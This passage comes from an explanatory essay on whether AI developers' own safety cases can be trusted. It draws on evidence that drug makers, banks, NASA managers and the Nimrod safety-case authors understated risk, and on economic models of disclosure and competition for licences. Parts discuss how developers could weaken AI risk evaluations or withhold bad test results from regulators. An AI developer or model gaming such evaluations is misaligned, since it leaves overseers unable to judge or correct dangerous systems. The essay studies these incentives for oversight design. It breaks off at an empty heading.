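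The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change than it sounds. The company must still provide confirmatory evidence in addition to its one trial, and Congress has allowed approval on that basis since 1997, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *One and Done*. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* notes that single-trial approval was already common for cancer drugs, so the main effect should be in other fields. According to BioPharma Dive, Makary and Prasad argued that technological advances let companies and the agency concentrate on designing one high-quality trial. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

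One trial can protect against luck as well as two can, if it is large enough and the FDA demands a stronger result. A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of succeeding in both of two trials, so the FDA would have to ask for a single result that chance would produce only once in 1,600 trials. If it keeps the ordinary test of significance, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing, and any further protection depends on the confirmatory evidence. A large trial also can't reveal flaws in its own design. If it enrols unusual patients or gives a rival drug at the wrong dose, enrolling more people makes the wrong answer more precise. A second trial helps with these flaws only if its design is different.

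### Two estimates of the same drug

In many countries, a drug company must win approval and also persuade a public body that the drug is worth its price. To do this, it submits a model, a set of calculations that predicts the drug's costs and benefits over patients' lifetimes. These models resemble safety cases more than trials do, because they combine data with many assumptions about things nobody has observed.

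NICE judges a drug mainly by its incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of the new treatment divided by the extra health it produces compared with the existing one:

ratio = (cost of new − cost of old) / (benefit of new − benefit of old)

Health economists measure the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health. A lower ratio means better value. For many years NICE generally looked for a ratio below £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In 2026 it raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000, according to *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds*.

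Published studies of a product's value for money tend to be more favorable when industry sponsors them. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review of economic studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that every company-sponsored study judged the sponsor's statin good value against the alternatives, including competitors' statins. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* reports that, in a registry of 8,192 economic studies of all kinds, the cost per quality-adjusted life year gained was below $50,000 in 78.7% of industry-sponsored studies and 65.4% of the rest. The two groups of studies evaluated different sets of products, however, and companies may mainly sponsor studies of products that are good value.

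NICE's early appraisals avoid this problem. For each one, the manufacturer submitted a model, and NICE commissioned a university team to assess the same drug at the same time, often using the same trials. In *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005) reviewed the first 62 appraisals and found 27 with comparable figures. The manufacturer's cost-effectiveness ratio was lower than the university team's in 21, the same in two and higher in four. They also compared all 54 available pairs of estimates, and the manufacturer's was lower in 25, the same in 29 and higher in none. This last figure seems inconsistent with the four higher ratios in the first count, but in both counts manufacturers erred in their own favour much more often than chance would explain.

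NICE did not choose these drugs for how good their manufacturers' models looked, so the selection effect that complicates the railway figures can't explain the gap.

### Where the manufacturers' optimism came from

*Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (Chauhan, Miners and Fischer, 2007) looks for the source of the gap by splitting the ratio into its four components for 32 of the first 82 appraisals. The manufacturer's figure for the cost of its own drug was higher than the university team's in only 9 of 32, and its figure for the benefit of the old treatment was higher in only 7 of 29. Their figures for the old treatment's cost and the new drug's benefit did not differ significantly.

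So manufacturers mostly claimed less than the university teams did for the treatments their drugs would replace, rather than more for their own drugs. This helps an applicant under any relative standard, and small changes in the estimates can have a large effect. Suppose a university team estimates that a new drug costs £20,000 and gives 2.0 QALYs, while the old one costs £8,000 and gives 1.6. The new drug then costs an extra £12,000 for 0.4 more QALYs, or £30,000 per QALY gained. If the manufacturer puts its drug's cost at £18,000 and the old drug's benefit at 1.5 QALYs, the extra cost is £10,000 for 0.5 more QALYs, or £20,000 per QALY. The two changed figures differ from the university's by at most 10%, but the cost per QALY falls by a third.

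Chauhan and colleagues had also hoped to identify the assumptions responsible, but the models differed so much in structure that the researchers ended up comparing only the time period covered, which did not differ systematically. They couldn't fully rule out that some of the differences arose because the two models assumed different severities of illness. Anyone judging between two safety cases could face the same difficulty. NICE's committees had to explain why they trusted one model over another, and three specialists working afterwards with all the documents often couldn't work out why the models' results differed.

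### When only the company builds a model

In 2005 NICE introduced a faster process in which only the manufacturer submits a full model. An independent academic group, now called an External Assessment Group, critiques the model and can change its assumptions to see how the results change. *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) examined 100 of these appraisals from 2009 to 2014.

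In 93 of them, the independent group reran the model with changes, typically about seven times. In about a third of these reports, the group corrected outright errors. In 89%, it tested matters of judgement, where it considered another assumption reasonable but didn't think the company was wrong.

The scrutiny made a large difference. NICE's committees issued a draft decision in 81 of the 100 appraisals and went straight to a final decision in the other 19. In 33 of those 81, the company's own cost-effectiveness ratio was below £20,000. The committee agreed in nine, put the ratio above £20,000 in four, and could not settle on a plausible figure in the remaining 20. Most drafts were negative, but 72 of the 100 drugs eventually got at least a restricted recommendation. In 23 cases the company offered a discount after the draft, and the decision improved in 15 of them. A company that couldn't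 defend its estimate could still make its drug better value by lowering the price, just as an AI developer that couldn't defend its risk estimate could add safeguards.

The estimates changed considerably during the appraisal of rivaroxaban, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The manufacturer put the ratio at £18,883 per QALY compared with warfarin, an older drug. The independent group ran 21 further analyses, with results of up to £62,568, and the committee accepted in its draft that the ratio could be that high. After the manufacturer did more work, the committee approved the drug with a final range of £2,870 to £29,500, which included the manufacturer's first figure and was far below the independent group's highest.

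Canada used a similar process for cancer drugs. Saluja, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*, compared manufacturers' and independent panels' estimates of the extra cost per quality-adjusted life year gained, for 73 uses of drugs between 2012 and 2018. The manufacturers' estimates averaged about C$134,000. The panels gave a low and a high estimate for each use, and these averaged about C$166,000 and C$365,000. In 52 of the 73 cases, the manufacturer's estimate was below the panel's low estimate.

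The panels' most common objection was that the model ran for too long. They raised it for 50 of the 73 uses and shortened the period for 49. Some models projected that patients with advanced cancers would survive for 30 to 40 years, which no trial had observed and doctors considered implausible. Saluja and colleagues found that companies and panels mostly agreed on extra costs and disagreed on extra benefits. The panels made their estimates by adjusting the company's model. Their low estimate is the fairer comparison with the company's, because the high one was partly a test of how bad things could be. The average gap using the low estimate was about 24%.

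### Are the independent estimates right?

A gap between two estimates doesn't show which is closer to the truth. University teams have their own reasons to err against a drug, since people may blame them if they approve one that disappoints, while patients who miss out on a good one may never know.

Panigrahi, Edwards and colleagues, who work for the drug company Pfizer, looked at 30 appraisals from 2023 in *Insights into NICE's Approach to Uncertainties in Health Technology Appraisals* (2024). They found that the committee sided with the independent group on most of the main points in dispute, and they suggest that this may undervalue new medicines and delay patients' access to them. In *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) reports that the figure NICE used was closer to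 the independent group's in 46 of 78 appraisals, and that the proportion rose from 55% in 2023–24 to 70% in 2024–25. The ABPI represents drug companies, which supplied the data themselves. It regards the rise as a sign that committees are becoming more averse to risk, but the rise could equally mean that company models are becoming more optimistic.

Predictions of long-term survival can be checked against what later happens to patients, but most are not. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* reports that NICE rigorously rechecks drugs it has placed in the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for promising treatments while more data come in, but that its other reviews are rarely comprehensive. The paper also describes an appraisal of pembrolizumab for cancers of the oesophagus and upper stomach, in which the committee considered four ways of predicting survival credible.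 They gave benefits of between 0.50 and 1.07 QALYs per patient, a difference that alone could halve or double the cost-effectiveness ratio. A company could pick the most favourable of the four and still defend it in good faith.

Even so, company optimism seems to explain much of the gap. Saluja and colleagues note that different academics sat on different Canadian panels, which makes a consistent bias against companies less likely, although academics could still share a cautious outlook. Some of the disputed assumptions, such as decades of survival with advanced cancer, are also implausible in themselves.

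NICE also has a simpler route for some drugs, which resembles the EU's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" AI models. *Clinical similarity in cost-comparison evaluations* describes how, since 2017, a company has been able to argue that its drug is likely to provide similar or greater benefits at similar or lower cost, compared with a drug NICE already recommends. The company then only has to compare costs and resource use, without a full economic model. This removes many of the assumptions that a company could skew in its favour, but makes the result depend much more on the claim that the two drugs are similar.

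### What slips through

Even a regulator that has seen every trial approves drugs whose benefits later prove doubtful. *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* reports on a study of the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, which approved cancer drugs for 68 uses between 2009 and 2013. At the time of approval, there was significant evidence of longer survival for 24 of these uses and of better quality of life for seven. After a median of 5.4 years on the market, the benefit was still uncertain for 33. Companies could get these drugs approved without hiding anything because the standard did not require them to show that patients would live longer or better.

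Trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, there would be 1,000 cases among a million patients. In 2017, Downing and colleagues reported that of 222 drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, about a third later had a safety problem serious enough for the agency to act. It withdrew very few of them, and usually added its most prominent warning to the label or issued a safety alert. The FDA could respond this way because the harms appeared one patient at a time and doctors reported them. Acting after approval would help less with an AI system whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

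Downing and colleagues also found that safety problems were more common among drugs approved close to the FDA's decision deadline. Reviewers may have hurried, or the most difficult applications may have taken the longest, and the association is consistent with both explanations. The FDA aims to finish a standard review within ten months of accepting the application, while the voluntary US framework for AI gives officials at most 30 days with a model before its release.

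## What happens when regulators rely on firms' own risk figures?

Banks tend to report lower risk when doing so saves them money, even though they don't have to outcompete anyone to benefit. Large banks can use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and researchers have compared the results with later defaults, trading losses and other banks' estimates for the same borrower. There is less data from engineering, but NASA managers and the people who wrote a British military safety case also understated serious dangers without competing against anyone for approval.

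### How a risk estimate sets a bank's capital

In banking rules, capital is the money a bank gets from its shareholders, and it absorbs the first losses when borrowers default. Governments set a minimum because depositors and taxpayers could otherwise bear much of the cost if the bank failed. Shareholders usually prefer less capital, since they earn a higher return when the bank lends mostly borrowed money.

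Under the first international agreement, Basel I of 1988, ordinary company loans all had the same risk weight of 100%, and banks needed capital worth 8% of the weighted amount. A loan to a shaky company required no more capital than a loan to a solid one. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the weight from their own estimate of the chance that the borrower would default within a year:

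capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures for how much a lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank needs. Suppose a bank lends a company €100 million without collateral. If the bank estimates the chance of default at 0.54%, the risk weight is 76% and the bank needs about €6.1 million of capital. At 0.38%, the risk weight is 65% and the bank needs about €5.2 million. With the lower estimate, the original €6.1 million would support about €117 million of lending.

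Under this system, a bank's capital requirement rises and falls with its own risk figure, unlike in ranked or threshold approval. The bank can therefore nearly always save capital by stating a lower risk. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had to add more expensive safeguards as its stated risk rose.

### Defaults on German loans

Behn and colleagues studied 1,603 German banks, of which 45, mostly the largest, chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved these models for one group of loans at a time over several years. During that period, each of the 45 estimated the chance of default for all these loans, but the estimates affected its capital only where supervisors had approved the model.

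Between 2008 and 2012, where the banks' estimates of the default rate determined how much capital they had to hold, the estimates averaged 1.8%, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted within a year. Where the estimates did not determine capital, and the banks had nothing to gain from optimism, the estimates were slightly too high, averaging 2.6% when 2.2% of the loans defaulted.

The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default in the coming year, and the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

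The next table divides the model-based loans into four equal groups by the bank's stated chance of default. The capital figures are for lending without collateral.

| Stated chance of default | Actual default rate compared with stated | Capital required per €100 lent | Capital required at the actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 times as high | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times as high | €3.9 | €7.8 |
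| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times as high | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times as high | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Behn and colleagues point out that banks understated risk most on the loans with the lowest stated default rates. Understatement saved the most capital there, because the risk weight rises steeply at low default rates and then flattens. Honest errors would produce some of this pattern too, since sorting loans by stated risk groups accidental underestimates among the loans that look safest. But honest errors should also have grouped overestimates among the loans that look riskiest, and the banks understated the risk of those loans as well. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks together would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

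Two other findings suggest that the banks knowingly understated risk. Those with the least capital understated it the most, while the pattern reversed among those with the most capital. Banks also charged more interest on the loans whose risk they understated, even when lending to the same company in the same year, so they seem to have charged for risk that they left out of their reports. The interest-rate evidence is weaker than the default figures because the rates were inferred indirectly, for a small part of the sample.

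The winner's curse could also explain some of the gap. A bank whose model is unusually optimistic about a company may be the keenest to lend to it, while more doubtful banks make no loan and report no estimate. Risk estimates for new loans would then be too low on average even if every bank was honest. Two findings fit this explanation: the understatement was larger for loans made just after the reform than for those made just before it, and banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply to them. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this explanation, but a bank that thought a borrower was unusually safe would have had little reason to charge it more.

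Supervisors had approved all these models and required the banks to recheck them every year. The models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at identifying which borrowers would default, but their estimates were too low overall. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time, so they had few defaults to judge each one by, and they couldn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Some models use subjective information, such as the quality of a company's management, so a bank can lower an estimate by leaving out bad news, without changing the approved model. Regulators have since agreed to limit how far a bank's own model can reduce its required capital.

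### Several banks, one borrower

Large companies often take out a single loan from a group of banks. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential US data to compare the default estimates that 15 banks gave for such loans between 2010 and 2013. They measured each estimate against the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above.

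Honest banks can disagree widely about risk. In research published by the Federal Reserve Board, nine banks' default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks gave consistently high or consistently low estimates. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces such disagreements partly to differences between the banks' credit models.

Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risks, which honest disagreement doesn't easily explain. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, a large difference given that the median estimate was 0.7%. Optimism by itself should have produced the opposite pattern, because a bank that understates its risks looks better capitalised.

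They also tested other explanations. The relationship held within individual banks, whose estimates were lower when their own capital was lower, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect bolder banks having less capital. Lack of skill would make a bank's estimates inaccurate but not consistently low. The pattern was at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan. Because these banks had other reasons to take part, the pattern is unlikely to result from banks with little capital joining only the loans they considered especially safe. It was also stronger for private companies, where banks have more discretion because less information is public.

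This study shows which banks estimated less risk than the others, but not which estimates were right. If all the banks understated the risk, the median was too low as well. An AI regulator couldn't make even this comparison using developers' safety cases, because each developer assesses a different system.

### Trading losses

Banks also need capital to cover losses on trading in shares, bonds and currencies. A bank calculates its "value at risk", the daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and regulators set its capital at a multiple of that figure. Anyone with the bank's daily results can count how often its losses exceeded its value at risk. With 63 trading days in a quarter, this should happen 0.63 times on average, however risky the trades are, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher figure.

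Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large North American and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.09 per quarter before 2007 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The banks' figures were too cautious in calm years and much too low during the financial crisis, although the average for the whole period, 0.54 per quarter, makes the banks look honest and competent.

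The crisis surprised nearly everyone, so the researchers controlled for conditions in each quarter and lasting differences between banks. A bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. They estimate that such a bank was understating its value at risk by about 20%.

Begley and colleagues used the penalty rules to test whether banks that ran short of capital just happened to have models that failed at the same time. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no penalty. From the fifth breach, regulators examine its model more closely and raise the multiple used to set its capital, which reaches its maximum at ten breaches. A bank just below the five-breach threshold therefore has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank just above it already faces much of the penalty. The quality of their models should differ much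 less sharply than these incentives. In the next quarter, banks just above the threshold had 2.48 breaches on average, compared with 0.50 for those just below. But the data contain only 24 cases in the middle penalty zone, and banks with more past breaches may have had somewhat worse models, so this test is less convincing than the main result.

The penalties also come too late to deter a bank that is short of capital now. Underreporting risk saves it capital immediately, and it may find it easier to raise more by the time regulators notice. Sizova also found underreporting in a larger dataset. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova suggest that banks do it through their choice of methods. A bank's reported risk depends on choices such as the simulation method and how much past data to include, and banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. A bank could defend many of these choices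 individually, as a drug company can defend its preferred way of predicting survival.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

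People also disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

The managers could have consulted the record of earlier rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the failure rate for a solid-fuel rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that with people on board, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

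NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before the programme ended in 2011. It lost two of them, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is a rate of 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. Feynman did his interviews after the Challenger accident, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic, so the 110 flights after it are a fairer test. NASA had made safety improvements by then and still lost Columbia. By the managers' figure, the chance of any loss in those flights was about 1 in 900.

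Feynman also described how NASA had gradually relaxed its standards. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. NASA also at first approved engine parts for only half the time that test samples had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, it approved them for the full running time at which it had found the earliest crack, and then stopped counting cracks as failures.

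NASA officials often argued that a risk was acceptable because earlier shuttle flights had survived it. This made past flights the standard for acceptable risk, and that standard got worse over time. The shuttle had no rival competing for permission to launch, but admitting to a risk of 1 in 100 could have delayed flights. Feynman accused managers of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but did not say whether they did so to persuade outsiders or one another.

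### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer (BAE Systems) and a Ministry of Defence team had completed its safety case the year before, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

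He concluded that the safety case had missed the main dangers, including the fire risks from a hot-air duct and an in-flight refuelling modification. He wrote that a competent safety case would have found these risks and prevented the accident. In passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, he reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. He blames its failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

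That record was real evidence, unlike the NASA managers' figure, but it couldn't rule out a rare fire or justify skipping the search for one. Nobody was using the safety case to choose between the Nimrod and another aircraft. The Nimrod was already in service, so its operators would have had to ground or modify it if the authors had found a serious danger. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, that military safety cases had sacrificed real safety for "paper safety". His review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases".

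### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem goes beyond badly written safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which supports the method, lists this confirmation bias first among her criticisms and notes that they echo Haddon-Cave's. She has also suggested that a regulator who reads such an argument may adopt its author's way of thinking instead of challenging it.

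Defenders reply that good practice already requires authors to look for counter-evidence, or "defeaters". By this standard, the Nimrod team failed to write a proper safety case, and Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the claim that companies only write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, citing research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case without this bias.

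Some practitioners doubt that safety cases are any worse than the alternatives. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft on the US regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, wrote that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment whether or not the rules require a safety case, and that he saw no systematic bias in how assessors judged them. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements of how many dangers either approach misses.

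Shuttle managers put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000 without the confirmation bias that can come from having to write a modern safety case, so abolishing safety cases wouldn't remove the temptation to understate risk. Requiring developers to look for counter-evidence would help more against honest overconfidence than against deliberate optimism. An assessor can check whether a developer has answered the possible flaws it lists in its argument, but it is much harder to tell whether the developer stopped looking when it began to find flaws that were expensive to fix.

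## Can competition make safety cases more truthful?

Competition can make safety cases more truthful if regulators can check the evidence and know which tests each developer ran. A developer's silence about a test may then suggest a bad result, and its rivals may gain by exposing it. The banks, NASA and the Nimrod team all understated risk, and none had a rival able to correct them. Economists have worked out the conditions under which such a rival would help, and in one respect their models favour ranked approval over a fixed limit. Those conditions hold for some claims about frontier AI, such as how a released model responds to misuse, but hardly at all for claims about the chance of a catastrophe.

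### How silence can give a developer away

Suppose four developers have measured the yearly risk from their systems, and the results are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in 10,000. Each can publish its result or keep quiet, but nobody can publish a false one, because the regulator would check. The regulator knows the four results but not which developer has which.

If all four keep quiet, the regulator can only assume the average, 2.5 in 10,000, for each of them. The developers with results of 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. The regulator now knows that the other two average 3.5, so the developer with a result of 3 publishes as well. The regulator can then work out that the one silent developer's result is 4. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

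Unravelling can happen without competition, because a single developer would face the same pressure to disclose from a regulator that assumed the worst about anything left out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that a decision-maker doesn't need competition if it is sophisticated enough to reason this way and knows what the parties want and what they could have disclosed. If it isn't sophisticated enough, competition generally won't make up for that unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

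Opposed interests can help even a naive regulator, one that believes every proven fact and draws no conclusions from what developers leave out. Suppose it has one licence to award, and the full evidence favours developer A over developer B. B publishes a test on which its system did better, and the regulator leans towards B. A replies with two tests on which B's system did worse. B can publish more facts in its favour, but A can always answer with the rest of the evidence, which supports A, so the regulator reaches the right decision. This works only if, for every wrong decision, somebody who prefers the right one has the evidence to prove it. A therefore needs to know about the tests on which B's system did worse.

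In practice, people often don't draw the right conclusion from silence. For *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player could disclose a private fact to another. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told.

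Even a perfectly sceptical regulator can't be sure whether a developer that reports no result is hiding a bad one or never ran the test. Suppose that half of all developers have no result and that their true risks also average 2.5 in 10,000. If every developer with a result of 3 or 4 hides it, the average risk among developers that report nothing is only about 2.8, so a developer with a 3 looks safer by hiding it. A developer could also avoid running a test whose result might look bad. The FDA largely avoids this problem because it learns of every drug trial in advance.

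### Advocates for opposite sides

Opposed interests also help when someone has to search for the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why it can be better to have two people argue opposite sides than to ask one neutral investigator to examine both. They consider how to motivate people when pay can depend on the final decision but not on how hard anyone searched.

Suppose a regulator asks one investigator to look for evidence that a system is safe and evidence that it is dangerous. The regulator will approve the system if it gets only evidence of safety, ban it if it gets only evidence of danger, and order a delay if it gets both or neither. If the investigator earns a bonus for a delay, they can get it by doing nothing. If the bonus is for an approval or a ban, an investigator who has found evidence on one side has a reason to stop, because evidence on the other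 side would turn the decision into a delay. The regulator can solve this by hiring two advocates, one with a bonus for approval and one with a bonus for a ban. Each then has a reason to keep looking for evidence on its own side, but also to hide evidence that helps the other.

An AI developer already has an incentive to argue for approval, but nobody automatically has an incentive to argue against it. A rival developer comes closest, but it wants the regulator to doubt its competitor's system without doubting systems like its own.

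### Competing for a single licence

Developers also choose how rigorously to test. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for its own tests, shows the regulator every result and decides when to apply. If the regulator can only approve or reject, the company stops testing as soon as the evidence is enough for approval. The regulator does better if it can require more tests, but a company facing a higher standard of evidence gives up sooner when early results are poor, even if its product is good. The regulator therefore gains by committing in advance to a slightly lower standard than it would otherwise insist on.

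In that model, a company never collects more evidence than it needs to pass. *Limited Capacity in Project Selection* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) shows that applicants collect more evidence when they compete for a limited number of places. In the paper's model, two applicants each design a test of their own project, and the decision-maker sees both the design and the result.

To apply their equations to AI, suppose that each of two systems has a 60% chance of being safe and that the regulator wants to be at least 90% sure that a system is safe before approving it. If the regulator can license both, each developer does best with a weak test that passes every safe system and one in six dangerous ones. A pass makes the regulator exactly 90% sure. The developer has a 67% chance of passing this test, compared with 60% for a conclusive test that no dangerous system could pass.

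If there is only one licence, two developers that both use the weak test each have a 44% chance of winning it. If one switches to the conclusive test, its chance rises to 60%, because the regulator prefers a system it knows is safe over one that is 90% likely to be safe. The rival's chance falls to 27%. If the rival switches too, each has a 42% chance, and neither can gain by going back to the weak test.

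| | Both can be licensed | Only one licence |
|---|---|---|
| Test that developers choose | Weak | Conclusive |
| Dangerous systems that pass | 1 in 6 | None |
| Average number of systems licensed | 1.33 | 0.84 |
| Share of licensed systems that are dangerous | 10% | 0% |

Boleslavsky and Cotton find that the regulator is better off with only one licence to grant unless both systems were very likely to be safe to begin with. If each system in the example had less than about an 18% chance of being safe, the developers' tests would not fully reveal whether the systems were safe, but they would still reveal more than if the regulator could license both. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that each applicant discloses more as the number of applicants grows, but that disclosure becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity.

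This is the best argument for ranked approval, and it seems to contradict the earlier finding that ranking favours developers with weak evidence. The results differ because the regulator in Boleslavsky and Cotton's model sees how each developer tested its system and discounts weak tests, while a regulator that ranks stated risks at face value does not discount them. If the regulator in the example saw only whether each system had passed, a developer would do better with the weak test than with the conclusive one, because its system would be more likely to pass. It would do better still with a test that every system passes.

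More rigorous evaluation could also lead developers to build worse systems, even as it gives regulators better evidence about them. In related work, Boleslavsky and Carlin find that applicants tend to invest less in the quality of their projects when evaluations become more informative.

### When more competitors bring more evidence

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, ask when competing parties reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded to maximise their joint gain. They find that the answer depends on what evidence each party can produce. Whatever the others reveal, each party must be able to bring about any more informative outcome by itself. Competition then never reveals less than collusion would, whatever the parties want.

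Suppose competing parties revealed less than they would if they colluded. Colluding would increase their joint gain, so at least one of them would be better off if the extra information were revealed. If that party could reveal it alone, it would, so the parties could not have settled on revealing less.

This last step can fail without the condition. Suppose two developers would both sell more if customers could compare the safety of their systems, but customers can do this only when both have published results from the same test. If neither has published, a developer can't make the comparison possible by publishing alone, so both may keep quiet indefinitely.

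Boleslavsky and Cotton contrast a criminal trial, where prosecution and defence both provide evidence about the same defendant, with a competition between projects, where applicants typically provide evidence only about their own. AI developers are mostly like the applicants, because they can't run each other's internal tests. Competition may still lead them to reveal more, as it does in Boleslavsky and Cotton's model, but Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition no longer guarantees it. Boleslavsky and Cotton also cite a model of financial markets in which competition can make companies disclose less.

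Competition can work even if developers don't publish every result. In a companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) let each party see its own results privately, but its choice of test is public and anything it says about the results can be verified. More competition still tends to bring out more information. If everyone knows that a developer ran a test, its silence about the result is suspicious again.

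A laboratory experiment, also called *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), supports part of the theory. Two competing players together revealed more than one player alone, and the person they were trying to persuade earned more. The theory had also predicted that the two players would reveal everything, but they didn't.

### What can rivals and regulators check?

The models of disclosure assume that nobody can get away with lying, but this is only partly true of AI safety cases. An assessor with access to an AI model can rerun a test and compare the scores, but can't check this way the judgements that turn those scores into an estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe.

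When listeners can't verify claims, competition can make honesty harder. *Project Selection and Competitive Cheap Talk* describes an experiment in which players told a decision-maker whether their own projects had high or low value. The results broadly matched the prediction that honesty becomes harder to sustain as the number of competitors grows. A player who admits to having a weak project is more likely to lose when there are more rivals, because at least one of them will probably claim to have a strong one.

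Asking more experts may not help either. In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement models a decision-maker who consults experts one at a time without knowing which are biased. Biased experts try to sound unbiased so that the decision-maker won't ask anyone else. As a result, the decision-maker can be worse off when more experts are available, when consulting them becomes cheaper, or even when a larger share of them are trustworthy.

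A rival can pay to use a released model, try to get round its safeguards and publish instructions that let others repeat the attack. It usually can't examine a model before release, or one that a developer uses only internally. It also can't see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's monitoring catches. The EU Code's "sufficient visibility" condition for reference models reflects the same limits. A rival will therefore tend to criticise a closed system after the release decision, and will focus on what outsiders can access.

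Even with full access, a regulator may struggle to tell a weak test from a strong one. Suppose two developers report that their models failed to give useful help with a biological weapon. One asked its model a fixed list of questions. The other spent months training its model to do the task and gave it specialised tools. The second result is much stronger evidence of safety, but both could appear in a summary as "no meaningful uplift". Unless the regulator gives credit for the extra work, the careful developer has spent more money and increased its chance of finding a danger it must report.

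### Publishing only the best results

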